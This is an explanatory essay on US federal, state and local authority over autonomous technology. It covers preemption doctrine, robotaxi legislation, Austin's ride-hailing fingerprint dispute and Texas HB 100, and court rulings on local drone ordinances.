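# Which level of government should control the deployment of autonomous AI systems

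## How authority is divided, and what preemption means

In the United States, the federal government, the fifty states, and local governments such as cities and counties all make law. For more than a decade they have fought over who may permit, restrict or stop new technology in public places, first ride-hailing apps and then drones and robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. They are now also fighting over AI models and AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, for example on websites. When two levels disagree, the outcome usually depends on preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law.

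In a typical dispute, a city wants a robotaxi service off its streets because the cars have stalled at traffic lights that had lost power and blocked fire engines. The state has licensed the company, so the cars keep running. Congress is considering a bill on driverless cars that would bind both the city and the state. It is rarely obvious which level of government has final authority, let alone which should have it.

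California, not the city, issues robotaxi permits in San Francisco. In the summer of 2026, after traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage, Mayor Daniel Lurie publicly backed a House bill on how autonomous vehicles behave around first responders, as DiFeliciantonio reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026). Another House bill, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would instead limit what states and cities may regulate, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). A House panel voted 12-11 in February to advance it.

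Suppose a city council passes an ordinance barring companies from running robotaxis in the city without a human on board. Whether the ordinance stands depends first on the state and then on Congress.

### Where a city gets its powers

The Constitution does not mention local governments. The Tenth Amendment leaves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, and a city has only the powers its state grants it. States differ so much in how they grant power to cities that the National League of Cities, in *Cities 101 Delegation of Power*, counts more than fifty separate legal and political situations.

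The stricter tradition, known as Dillon's Rule, goes back to an 1868 ruling by Judge John F. Dillon of Iowa. Under the rule, a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grants necessarily or fairly imply, and those that are indispensable, not merely convenient, to the city's declared purposes. If there is reasonable doubt whether the state conferred a power, the city does not have it. Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge, replied in 1871 that cities have some inherent right to govern themselves, and courts in a few states followed him for a time. The US Supreme Court settled the matter in Dillon's favour in 1907, in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh*.

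Dillon's Rule made it hard for cities to try anything new. State legislatures met for short sessions every other year, so a city had to wait for one and then lobby. Many states responded with home rule, a standing grant of authority over a defined range of local matters. Ballotpedia's *Home rule* lists Missouri in 1875 and California in 1879 as the first two states to adopt it. Home rule gives cities more power than Dillon's Rule does, but that power still comes from the state, which can narrow it.

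In a Dillon's Rule state, the city's lawyers have to find a statute that authorises the human-on-board ordinance. If all they find is an old law that lets cities license taxis, the case depends on whether a robotaxi is a taxi. Courts resolve doubt against the city, so the city will probably lose. A home-rule city is in a much better position because managing traffic is ordinary municipal business. Its ordinance has a good chance of standing until the state legislature overrides it.

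Many state legislatures have already limited cities' power to regulate robotaxis. The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) describes three common situations in *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026). Florida and Texas, among other states, explicitly forbid cities to regulate any part of robotaxi testing or operation. California runs its own permit system, which supersedes local permitting. Washington and Illinois are still working out a framework, and NACTO expects it to leave cities some authority. A city ordinance regulating robotaxis would be void in Florida and Texas, and would probably be invalid in California. Cities have much reason to worry about federal law only in Washington and Illinois, where such an ordinance is likely to survive state law.

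### How federal law displaces local law

The Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state law. Courts treat city ordinances as state law for this purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains words that displace state law, and implied when a court infers the displacement from the structure and purpose of the federal scheme.

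The scope of express preemption depends almost entirely on the statute's wording. Congress tends to reuse a few stock phrases, and the Supreme Court has given several of them fairly settled meanings.

| What the federal statute displaces | How the Supreme Court reads the phrase | The human-on-board ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Laws "related to" robotaxi services | Broadly: a law falls if it refers to the subject or has a significant effect on it | Falls |
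| Laws on a subject once a federal rule is "covering" it | Narrowly: the federal rule must substantially subsume the subject | Stands until a federal agency issues a rule on staffing |
| Requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones | Literally, even if a company could obey both sets | Falls, if staffing is within the statute's scope |
| Vehicle standards not "identical" to the federal standard | As a bar on differing standards for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance | Arguable |

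The last row shows existing law for cars. Federal regulators have traditionally handled the vehicle and states the driver, so the city would argue that its ordinance regulates who sits in the car, not how the car performs. The company would answer that in a robotaxi the driver is a piece of equipment. Both arguments are reasonable, which is a large part of why companies want Congress to write a new clause.

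Implied preemption comes in two main forms. Under field preemption, states may not add any rules of their own, even ones that agree with federal law, because federal regulation is so pervasive or the federal interest so dominant. The Court has found such fields in nuclear safety, aircraft noise and the registration of foreign nationals, but it has said that a long and detailed federal scheme does not by itself occupy a field. Road traffic would be an unlikely candidate for field preemption because states have always policed much of it.

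If Congress occupied the field of driverless-car safety, the council's motive might matter. In 1983 the Court upheld a California law that blocked new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about waste disposal, because the state's concern was economic and federal law occupied only the field of nuclear safety. By analogy, an ordinance could survive if the council passed it to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but not if the council passed it to protect pedestrians. The Court has since limited that inquiry into motive, however, to activities at the core of federal nuclear authority.

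Conflict preemption, the other implied form, covers two situations. In the first, nobody can obey both laws. The Court's example is a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law against selling avocados with less than 8%. The ordinance easily passes this test because a company can obey both laws by putting a person in the car. It would fail only if federal law required the car to be empty. The city could not then argue that the company can obey both laws by staying away. The Court rejected the same argument in a case about generic drugs, reasoning that if "stop selling" counted as compliance, no two laws would ever conflict.

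The second situation, obstacle preemption, is more dangerous for the city. A company could obey both laws, but the local one gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases on car safety. In *Geier v. American Honda*, federal rules had let manufacturers choose among several passive restraints so that airbags would spread gradually. A state lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag would have undone that choice, and the Court held that federal law preempted the suit. In *Williamson v. Mazda*, the rules let manufacturers choose between two kinds of rear seatbelt, but regulators had allowed the choice for minor reasons of design and cost, so the Court let the lawsuit proceed.

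A court would have to decide whether Congress meant to protect a company's choice to run a car with nobody in it or just left that choice open. The SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced, gives a company good evidence that Congress meant to protect it. The Act's stated purposes include "encouraging the testing and deployment" of automated vehicles, and it provides that federal safety standards may not require manual controls in a car built only for driverless use. An ordinance requiring a human able to take the wheel would conflict directly with that policy. An ordinance requiring only an attendant would be slightly easier to defend.

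Two things would help the city. First, courts sometimes presume that federal law leaves the states' historic powers over health and safety in place unless Congress clearly meant otherwise. However, the Supreme Court applies this presumption inconsistently, and since 2016 several appeals courts have stopped using it where a statute has an express preemption clause. Second, Justices Thomas and Gorsuch want to abandon obstacle preemption because they think judges should not strike down state laws over purposes that Congress never enacted. According to the Congressional Research Service, theirs was a minority view as of 2023.

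Preemption can also be divided into floor and ceiling preemption, a distinction that matters more to the politics than the doctrinal categories do. Floor preemption sets a minimum and lets lower governments go further. Ceiling preemption forbids them to set stricter rules than the higher government's. The SELF DRIVE Act would require that a passenger in a driverless car be able to command it to come to a safe stop, and then get out. The city could also require a human operator if that rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. The safety requirement can have identical wording in both cases, so readers can learn little from a bill's safety provisions about how much authority it leaves to lower governments.

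Congress can also limit what a law preempts by including a savings clause, which lists the powers or claims the law leaves in place. Some of these clauses protect state laws directly. For instance, a federal statute on real-estate settlements leaves in place state laws that protect consumers better than it does. Others provide that obeying federal standards does not excuse a company from liability, which helps an injured pedestrian who sues but does little to protect the ordinance. A third type preserves existing legal remedies. The Court has read one such clause as ruling out field preemption, but not as protecting state laws that conflict with federal aims.

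The most useful precedent for the city is *City of Columbus v. Ours Garage*, a case about tow trucks. A federal law preempted state and local rules on motor carriers but saved "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles", without mentioning cities. The Court held that the clause also protected municipal safety rules, because a state may ordinarily delegate its authority to its cities. If a federal robotaxi law had a similar clause, the ordinance could survive, provided that the state had delegated the power and the rule really was about safety. In contrast to the nuclear case, the motive that saves the ordinance would be protecting pedestrians rather than jobs. Even then, the ordinance might be preempted, because the Court found implied preemption in *Geier* despite a savings clause in that statute.

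### What a local government can actually hold

The ordinance's validity is a separate question from how much control it gives the city. A veto point is a body whose refusal is enough to stop a deployment in its territory. The state licensing agency in the example is a veto point. The city may or may not be one, and local powers short of a veto differ considerably.

Permission power is authority to require approval before a company deploys a system. A city with this power is a veto point, because no service starts if the city does nothing. Condition power is authority to limit how, where or when an approved system operates. In November 2026, the District of Columbia, which has no state above it, was considering a bill that would set such limits. The revised version would cap each operator at 200 vehicles and let a district agency set the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to *DC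 Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026).

Stop power is the authority to halt or restrict a system already in service, for example after a crash. It puts the burden of acting on the government, whereas permission power puts it on the company. The last category is the right to be heard, which lets a government comment, report incidents or receive data, but not decide. Cities often lack even this right. NACTO finds that city staff rarely have access to the data they need to judge how robotaxis affect congestion or safety.

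The lines blur in practice. On paper the human-on-board ordinance is a condition. But the saving in a robotaxi is the driver's wage, and a company that has to pay someone to sit in every car may well not come. A condition can be a ban if it is expensive enough, and courts and companies both know it. Each of the cases, from ride-hailing to AI models, will be read for which of the four powers the local government had, since a city that "lost" may have lost a veto or only a seat at a hearing. (What several veto points in a row do to safety is a separate question, with formal models of its own.)

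### The usual case for each level

The argument for local control is that cities know their streets and answer to the people who use them. Police officers and firefighters deal with robotaxis at crashes, fires and parades, so they can tell whether a company's emergency procedures work as described. Transport departments told NACTO that police and fire departments were their most valuable allies. Small details matter too, such as how crews mark a lane closure so that an automated car will recognise it. A resident with a complaint can reach a council member far more easily than a federal regulator, and can vote against that member at the next election.

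The classic argument for state control comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 Supreme Court case. Oklahoma required a licence to enter the ice business and granted one only where the existing supply was inadequate. Ernest Liebmann sold ice without a licence and challenged the law, and the Court sided with him, as Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts. Brandeis wrote that a single state may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country" (Center for the Study of Federalism, *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*). Fifty states can try different rules on driverless cars, and the others can copy what works. However, the experiment Brandeis defended was itself a permission requirement that kept newcomers out. The legal scholar Roderick Hills, quoted by the Congressional Research Service,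 also argues that state regulation makes Congress a more honest and accountable regulator.

Supporters of national rules argue that a firm operating everywhere faces overlapping and sometimes contradictory requirements, and that local officials may lack technical expertise and may have little reason to consider people outside their city. When the SELF DRIVE Act came before the House panel, Honda praised it for promising "a single national standard" and Tesla said that a clear national framework would save lives, Fox News reported. Supporters also point to spillovers, the effects of one place's rules on people elsewhere. If one state required a human in the cab, a driverless truck on an interstate route would have to pick somebody up at the border, and shippers in neighbouring states would bear part of the cost without having had a vote. By mid-2026, Congress had moved furthest on trucking.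 In May a House committee voted 62-2 for a transportation bill with a federal framework for driverless trucks, which Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe as a shift away from a state-by-state patchwork.

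## Ride-hailing: Austin's fingerprint rule and the Texas law that overrode it

A ride-hailing company matches passengers with drivers through an app. When the two largest, Uber and Lyft, spread across American cities after 2012, city governments regulated taxis almost everywhere and expected to regulate ride-hailing too. By late 2018, most states had taken away some or all of cities' power to do so. Austin, Texas, is a useful case because its residents voted directly on the question and sided with the city, but the state overruled them a year later.

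### Austin, 2015 to 2017

In December 2015 Austin's city council passed an ordinance requiring fingerprint-based criminal background checks for ride-hailing drivers. Under a last-minute compromise from Mayor Steve Adler and council member Ann Kitchen, the city would offer drivers incentives to give their fingerprints, aiming for 50% of drivers by August 2016, 85% by December and 99% by February 2017. The Austin Chronicle (2016) reported that at the start of 2016 the city had not yet defined any penalty for missing these targets.

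Uber and Lyft funded a political committee that gathered signatures for Proposition 1, a ballot measure that would have replaced the ordinance with one the companies backed, without fingerprinting. According to Fortune (2016), no major US city had put such rules to a vote before. The companies spent more than $8.6 million, according to the Institute for Justice (2016), a libertarian law firm. Their opponents had at most a few hundred thousand dollars.

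The companies lost the vote on May 7, 2016. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported 48,673 votes against the proposition and 38,539 for it, so the campaign cost the companies about $223 for each vote they won. Turnout was about 17%.

Both companies stopped service in Austin on the following Monday, almost nine months before the deadline for near-universal fingerprinting. It is hard to believe that they found the rule unworkable. Houston and New York City also required fingerprints at the time, and Uber operated in both, though Lyft had left Houston and Uber was threatening to. David Butts, who led the campaign against the proposition, thought Uber had decided to "make Austin an example to the nation", a remark that appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber and Lyft to leave Austin. Why do they oppose fingerprinting?*

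Smaller companies, including Fasten, Fare and the local nonprofit RideAustin, moved in and accepted the rule, so Austin still had ride-hailing service after losing two brands. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017) notes that ride-hailing firms were still operating under fingerprint requirements in Austin and Houston a year later.

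The day after the vote, Charles Schwertner, a Republican state senator, announced a bill to replace the cities' rules with statewide ones. Whittaker (2016), in *Lege Considers Protecting TNCs From Voter Tyranny*, pointed to a recent precedent in which the petrochemical industry got the legislature to override the city of Denton's ban on fracking. The Texas legislature meets in odd-numbered years, so the companies had to wait until 2017, when House Bill 100 passed the House 110-35 and the Senate 21-9. A Texas law takes effect immediately only if two-thirds of all members of each chamber vote for it, which in the 31-member Senate means at least 21 votes. The governor signed the bill at the end of May, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin immediately. Fare and Fasten both stopped operating there within about a year, and RideAustin lasted until 2020.

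### What the law took from the cities

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100* makes regulating ride-hailing companies, their drivers and their cars "an exclusive power and function of this state". Under the bill, they "may not be regulated by a municipality or other local entity", including through taxes, extra licences or permits, rates, operational or entry requirements, or "other requirements". Twenty Texas cities already had ordinances on the subject, and a separate section of the bill voided them all.

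The Texas law is ceiling preemption that leaves cities almost no power over ride-hailing. It gave both permission power and stop power to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The department must issue a permit to any company that meets the statutory requirements and pays a fee, and only the department can suspend or revoke a permit. Airports and cruise-ship terminals may still set conditions and charge fees, but may not add requirements for drivers. Cities keep their ordinary traffic rules, provided that they apply them equally to ride-hailing cars and other cars.

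The law also gave cities no right to data. A company may share data with a city by voluntary agreement, and whatever it gives to the state is exempt from public-records requests. The legislature has since extended the clause overriding city rules to cover delivery companies, as Counsel Stack's *Sec. 2402.003. Controlling Authority* (2026) shows. In 2017 it took much the same approach to driverless cars.

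HB 100 requires ride-hailing companies to check each driver every year against a commercial criminal-records database and the national sex-offender website, and to refuse anyone convicted of certain offences, including theft, fraud and violence, in the previous seven years. It also settles drivers' employment status, which had little to do with Austin's ordinance. Drivers are independent contractors "for all purposes" if the company leaves them free to choose their hours and territory and to work for others, and both sides agree to that status in writing.

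### The method

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title for businesses whose plans depend heavily on getting the law changed. Its main example is Uber, whose method it describes in some detail.

The company launches without asking permission, arguing that the taxi code does not cover it because the code was written before apps existed. Whether a court would agree matters less than it seems, because the company keeps growing until the dispute is settled. Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand in San Francisco, its first city, and it paid its drivers' fines in Paris. A regulator's credible promise not to enforce the old law helps the company as much as a new law would.

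Meanwhile the company builds a base of users faster than officials can react. Uber cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid drivers the difference itself. The low fares gave it a constituency of riders who would complain if a politician took the service away.

When a regulator does act, the company gets those users to lobby against the decision. After Virginia's motor-vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote to him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. When New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" view to its app that always showed a 25-minute wait. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five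 days and dropped the plan.

Barry and Pollman group state and local law together as well suited to this method. Both change faster than federal law and cost less to influence, and a company can choose where to fight first and survive some defeats. Napster and Aereo, by contrast, were sued in federal court under federal copyright law and went bankrupt.

*Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report from two labour advocacy groups, draws on lobbying records and legislators' emails in six states to describe a repeated sequence in which the company threatens to suspend a popular service in a city, or does suspend it, and then asks the state legislature to end the crisis. In 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states. In Ohio and Oregon it wrote or co-wrote the original draft of the legislation. The report is openly hostile to the companies, and terms like "manufactured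 crisis" are its own interpretation, but Austin fits the sequence closely.

Austin also shows that a company can win a state override even when its attempt to mobilise users fails, as it did there, expensively and in public. This supports the interpretation in Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018). *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* examines Uber's politics in cities, state legislatures and courts, and describes a pattern in which a new entrant disregards the existing rules and then obtains separate ones for itself, while its competitors remain under the old rules. In Texas, for example, cities still regulate taxis. Collier, Dubal and Carter call the result "challenger capture" and regard it as driven by elites. Riders and drivers are numerous but have no independent organisation, so the company speaks for them when their interests happen to match its own.

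*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) takes a more generous view of this sort of conduct, finding overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in it. Voters can indeed judge a service better once they have used it. The Texas legislature is also elected, and it answers to people outside Austin who want a ride into the city. Supporters of HB 100 said that a "patchwork" of city rules made it difficult for drivers to pick up passengers in both San Antonio and Austin.

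The patchwork argument is a good reason for a common state permit but a weaker one for a ceiling on city requirements. Texas could have let drivers who qualified under the state's rules work everywhere except in cities that chose to require fingerprints, where they would have needed one extra check. The legislature was choosing both who should write the rules and how strict they should be. The two choices are easy to confuse because the companies wanted a particular answer to each.

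### How far it spread

Colorado passed the first state law on ride-hailing in 2014. By May 2017, according to the Texas A&M institute, 37 states had overridden some or all local authority over the industry. Borkholder and colleagues counted 41 at the start of 2018, and the only industry they could find with a higher count was firearms, where 43 states preempted all or nearly all local regulation. Racabi, in *State TNC and MC Legislation*, counted 42 states for ride-hailing in October 2018.

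The statutes behind these totals vary considerably. Many cover the same things as HB 100 (taxes, licences, rates, entry and operating rules) and leave cities in control of airports, traffic and parking. Others are much narrower. Economic Policy Institute's *Gig Economy*, a state-by-state table, lists Hawaii and South Dakota only for blocking local insurance rules, and California only for a 2017 law that lets a driver work statewide on a single business licence. A few states let cities ban ride-hailing but not regulate it in any other way. Illinois did the opposite of Texas and adopted floor preemption, which bars cities from being less restrictive than the state.

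Racabi also found that 32 states had addressed drivers' employment status, usually to reinforce their position as contractors. Legislatures did not need to do that to respond to city ordinances on background checks, which suggests that the companies wanted more from the states than relief from city rules.

In Texas, a Republican state overrode a Democratic city, but Democratic governors and legislatures passed similar laws in Colorado, Delaware and Rhode Island. In 2020 voters in California, the most populous state, approved Proposition 22, which preempts local regulation of ride-hailing, according to Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*. The measure was a victory for the companies that had lost the referendum in Austin.

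Minnesota did not override local ride-hailing rules until 2024, when Minneapolis set minimum pay for drivers and Uber and Lyft threatened to leave. The legislature then adopted statewide pay rules. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *181C.10 Statewide Regulations* (2024) bars local governments from regulating the matters the state law covers or demanding related data. Drivers still got a pay floor, which Texas drivers never did, so a city that loses local control does not always lose the policy it wanted.

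### New York and Seattle

New York City kept its authority. In August 2018, three years after de Blasio backed down, the city council froze new licences for ride-hailing cars for a year and told the city's taxi commission to set minimum pay for drivers.

Part of the explanation is that the launch-first method never worked properly in New York City. The Taxi and Limousine Commission already licensed all hired cars and fingerprinted their drivers, and Uber started with licensed cars and drivers. Lyft tried to launch without them in 2014. The state attorney general went to court, complaining that the company had "simply waltzed into New York and set up shop", and Lyft agreed to use licensed drivers. Unlike in Texas, the city and state were on the same side. When New York's legislature opened the rest of the state to ride-hailing in 2017, it exempted the city from the new statewide rules.

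New York's size also mattered. It was the country's biggest taxi market, and a company would have hurt itself far more by leaving it than by leaving Austin. The form of the 2018 rule probably helped as well, because a freeze on new cars, unlike a ban, takes nothing away from anyone on the day it passes, and it protects the drivers already working from further competition. Uber had put its drivers in television advertisements against the cap in 2015, but driver organisations supported one in 2018, after a series of suicides among the city's professional drivers.

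In 2015 Seattle's council gave ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively, including over pay, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued under federal antitrust law. Federal labour law lets employees bargain collectively, but independent contractors who agree on prices among themselves are, on the face of it, a cartel. In its defence, the city relied on a doctrine that exempts anticompetitive arrangements when a state chooses them as policy.

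In May 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle* that the exemption did not apply. A city can use it only if the state has clearly authorised the restraint on competition and, where private parties set the prices, actively supervises them. Washington had authorised cities to regulate hired cars, but its law did not mention letting drivers and companies negotiate the fees between them, and no state official supervised the bargaining. The court rejected a separate argument that federal labour law preempted the ordinance.

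The case involved no federal statute on ride-hailing. Seattle lost because the immunity it needed belongs to states, and a city can claim it only through the state. In 2022 Washington's legislature set statewide pay standards for drivers and stopped cities from adding most new rules.

### What happened to safety and access

Austin's fight was ostensibly about protecting passengers from dangerous drivers, but the evidence on that point is poor. Fingerprints tie a criminal record to a person rather than a name, so an applicant cannot escape a record by using an alias. According to Fortune (2016), the companies answered that their own checks of addresses, driving histories and criminal records were more comprehensive. A legal commentary on JD Supra lists further objections to fingerprint checks, including long delays and incomplete or incorrect official records, which can clear a guilty applicant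 or reject an innocent one.

The two systems also differ in which convictions disqualify a driver. R Street Institute's *Uber and Lyft leave Austin over fingerprint requirement* reports that Austin's taxi rules allowed people with convictions, even for homicide or sexual assault, to drive if they had shown good conduct and steady employment since release. HB 100 is stricter about recent convictions but weaker at detecting them. Determining which system protects passengers better would require assault rates per trip under each, adjusted for differences between cities, and nobody produced such figures during the campaign.

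The most informative numbers come from Massachusetts, which added a state-run check to the companies' own. In 2017 it rejected about 8,200 of roughly 71,000 drivers whom the companies had already cleared. The state did not use fingerprints, but it looked further back than the companies did and applied its own criteria, so the rejected drivers were not necessarily dangerous. The rejections show that a second check by a public body changes who drives, and that a state can run one as well as a city can.

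Researchers have studied traffic deaths much more thoroughly, and they disagree. In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020) compared the change in fatal crashes after ride-hailing arrived in US cities with the change in cities it had not yet reached. They found that deaths rose by about 3%, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. Driving and congestion also increased, which would explain the rise.

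Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, argued that the date a ride-hailing service arrives is a bad measure of how much people use it, because the date explained less than 3% of the variation in ride-hailing between neighbourhoods. Their results using arrival dates were inconsistent and statistically insignificant. Using Uber's monthly trip counts for each census tract, they found that ride-hailing had cut alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%, mostly at night and on weekends.

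The second study measures exposure much better, and the timing of its results fits the obvious mechanism, drunk people taking a ride home. But it depends on data from the company with the most at stake, and the neighbourhoods where Uber grew fastest may have been changing in other ways. If the study is right, a city that drives ride-hailing away will have more road deaths, though Austin's replacement firms presumably reduced that effect. Neither study compares city control with state control, so neither can show whether HB 100 made anyone safer.

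The written rules differ most plainly on wheelchair access. Under HB 100, a company must let passengers say that they need an accessible vehicle and may not charge them extra. If it has no such vehicle to send, it must refer them to another provider if there is one. Each company also had to run a two-year pilot in one of its four largest Texas markets and report how many accessible cars it had and how long passengers waited, but the law set no target for either. Borkholder and colleagues report that disability advocates regard the companies' failure to provide accessible vehicles as a breach of disability law, and state ride-hailing statutes generally require little more than a written policy against discrimination. New York's 2018 freeze exempted wheelchair-accessible cars, so a company that wanted to grow there had a commercial reason to add them.

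## Drones: Newton's ordinance and federal control of the air

Austin lost control of ride-hailing to Texas, but cities that tried to regulate drones came into conflict with the federal government, because Congress had put the air under national control long before consumer drones existed. A federal statute gives the United States "exclusive sovereignty of airspace". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots and aircraft and writes the rules of flight, including those that protect people and property on the ground.

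Landowners kept a small claim to the air above their land. An old common-law maxim gave them everything above it, up to the heavens. The Supreme Court largely discarded the maxim in *United States v. Causby* (1946), but reasoned that a landowner owns at least as much of the air as he can use in connection with the land. Thomas Lee Causby raised chickens beside an airfield near Greensboro, North Carolina. Military planes came in 67 feet above his house, and panicked chickens died flying into the walls. The Court held that flights so low and so frequent had taken part of Causby's property, and that the government owed him compensation.

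The Court did not say how many feet that was. This rarely matters for manned aircraft, which spend most of their time far above anyone's roof, but drones fly in the layer that *Causby* left unsettled. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet and set no minimum height. *Causby* is also of limited use to a city, because it lets an owner claim compensation when flights spoil the use of the land but does not let a city council regulate the air over everybody's land.

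### Newton's four rules

Newton, a suburb of Boston, adopted a drone ordinance in December 2016. Council members had proposed one the year before, mainly to protect residents' privacy. The ordinance covered every drone under 55 pounds, and a second violation carried a $50 fine. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA pilot's certificate and several drones, sued over four of its rules. In September 2017 the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts struck down all four in *Singer v. City of Newton*. No federal court had struck down a local drone ordinance before, according to Holland & Knight's *Local Drone Law Struck Down by Federal Preemption*.

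Singer's broadest argument was that field preemption barred all local drone rules. Newton replied that the FAA had expressly invited cities to regulate drones alongside it. Judge William Young accepted neither position. When the FAA issued its main rules for small drones in 2016, it wrote that states and cities might be best placed to handle some matters, such as privacy, and that federal regulation generally does not reach land use, zoning or trespass. Because the FAA expected some local regulation of drones, the field preemption argument failed. But the FAA had not approved any particular local law, so each of Newton's rules still had to survive conflict preemption.

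The first rule required owners to register their drones with the city clerk. The FAA already ran a national register, and in 2015 it had announced that no state or city could add its own without FAA approval, which Newton never sought. The city's one decent argument relied on a recent federal appeals court ruling that the FAA could not make hobbyists register model aircraft. Newton claimed the right to fill that gap. Young answered that the ordinance covered more than hobbyists, since it required everyone to register.

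Two more rules required pilots to get the owner's consent to fly below 400 feet over private land, and the city's consent to fly at any height over city property. Because the FAA's own limit was 400 feet, pilots could not avoid the private-land rule by flying higher, so they needed consent from the city or a landowner wherever they flew in Newton. Young called the result "an essential ban on drone use" in Newton and held that it thwarted Congress, which in 2012 had told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace.

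The last rule required operators to keep their drones in sight. The FAA had a similar requirement, but it let a designated observer watch the drone instead and could waive the requirement. Newton's ordinance allowed neither. Young's reasoning here comes close to the field preemption he had just rejected. He relied on decisions holding that Congress has occupied the field of aviation safety, including one that stopped Rhode Island from applying its drug-testing law to airline pilots. The two positions are compatible if the field is aviation safety rather than drones, but Young did not say this explicitly in his opinion.

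*Singer* is a weaker precedent than its place as the first such ruling suggests. It is one trial judge's decision, which no other court has to follow, and Newton's lawyers never responded specifically to the conflict arguments, which were decisive. A city committee had already recorded in March 2016 that federal law preempted municipal rules on commercial drones.

### Texas and the press photographers

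The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, took a much more generous view of local power in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024). The case concerned a 2013 Texas law that restricts drones in two ways. Its surveillance provisions make it an offence to photograph a person or private property from a drone with intent to conduct surveillance, with at least 21 exemptions, including one for professors but none for the press. Its no-fly provisions ban flights below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as refineries.

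Journalists challenged both sets of provisions, on different grounds. They challenged the surveillance provisions mainly under the First Amendment, but lost. The court reasoned that a small, silent drone can take pictures from angles a snooper could not ordinarily reach, and that Texas has a substantial interest in protecting privacy. Because the journalists challenged the law as a whole before any of them had been prosecuted, a reporter charged under it can still raise the First Amendment as a defence.

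The preemption claim concerned only the no-fly provisions. The Fifth Circuit rejected it using much the same evidence as Young. In 2016 the FAA had considered adding a preemption clause to its drone rules but chose to leave the question to individual cases. Its 2023 guidance to states and cities also listed low-altitude security restrictions over critical infrastructure as an example of a local rule that would probably not be preempted. The court also found that Texas could not be obstructing any federal goal of uniform or exclusive regulation, because the FAA "has never pursued such goals".

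That is hard to reconcile with the guidance, in which the FAA claims exclusive authority over aviation safety at every altitude. The court also left out half of the FAA's example, which concerned restrictions that still let drones cross at higher altitudes. Under the 400-foot limit, most small drones have no higher altitude to use, except close to tall structures. Newton lost on that point. A law-firm commentary, *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments*, calls the misreading "especially problematic" and warns that the decision may encourage similar laws in other states.

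The result is easier to defend than the reasoning, because Texas closed the airspace only over particular sites, whereas Newton closed it over an entire city. Texas also exempts commercial operators who comply with FAA rules, although apparently no longer over prisons. A delivery drone may therefore fly over a Texas refinery, but under Newton's ordinance it would have needed permission to fly over a backyard.

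### Where the FAA draws the line

The FAA first issued guidance on state and local drone laws in December 2015. It recommended that lawmakers consult the agency before restricting altitude or flight paths, or requiring special equipment or training, according to sUAS News' *FAA Issues Fact Sheet on State and Local UAS Laws* (2015). The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023), which replaced that guidance, states that the agency alone regulates drone safety and rejects some readers' interpretation that such rules were open to negotiation.

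The FAA first considers a law's purpose. Federal law preempts any state or local law aimed at aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace, even one that copies an FAA rule word for word. This covers laws on flight paths, altitude limits, pilot licences and compulsory equipment such as geofencing software, which keeps a drone out of a marked area. A law with another purpose normally stands if it does not conflict with an FAA rule or impair drones' reasonable use of the air. Privacy, trespass, land use and launch sites are therefore largely local matters.

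As in the 1983 nuclear case, a law's stated purpose can affect whether it survives. Newton said its rules would "promote the public safety and welfare", a phrase that would be harmless in almost any other ordinance but could hurt this one. The FAA's test also treats Newton's rules somewhat differently than the court did.

| Newton's rule | Court's ruling in 2017 | Probable result under the FAA's 2023 guidance |
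|---|---|---|
| Register every drone with the city clerk | Preempted | Survives if the register is purely administrative |
| Get the landowner's consent to fly below 400 feet | Preempted | Preempted as a blanket rule; survives if limited to low flights that substantially interfere with the use of the land |
| Get the city's consent to fly over city property | Preempted | Preempted citywide; low-altitude privacy limits over parks or schools have a better chance |
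| Keep the drone in the operator's sight | Preempted | Preempted |
| Do not interfere with manned aircraft | Stands, because nobody challenged it | Preempted as a safety rule |
| Do not use a drone to spy on people | Stands, because nobody challenged it | Survives |

The row on registration shows how much can depend on the agency's current opinion. Young struck that rule down largely because the FAA said in 2015 that nobody else could register drones, and the FAA has since softened its position. The rule on manned aircraft is the least objectionable in the ordinance and duplicates federal law, yet, even more oddly, it is void under the FAA's theory because it concerns safety.

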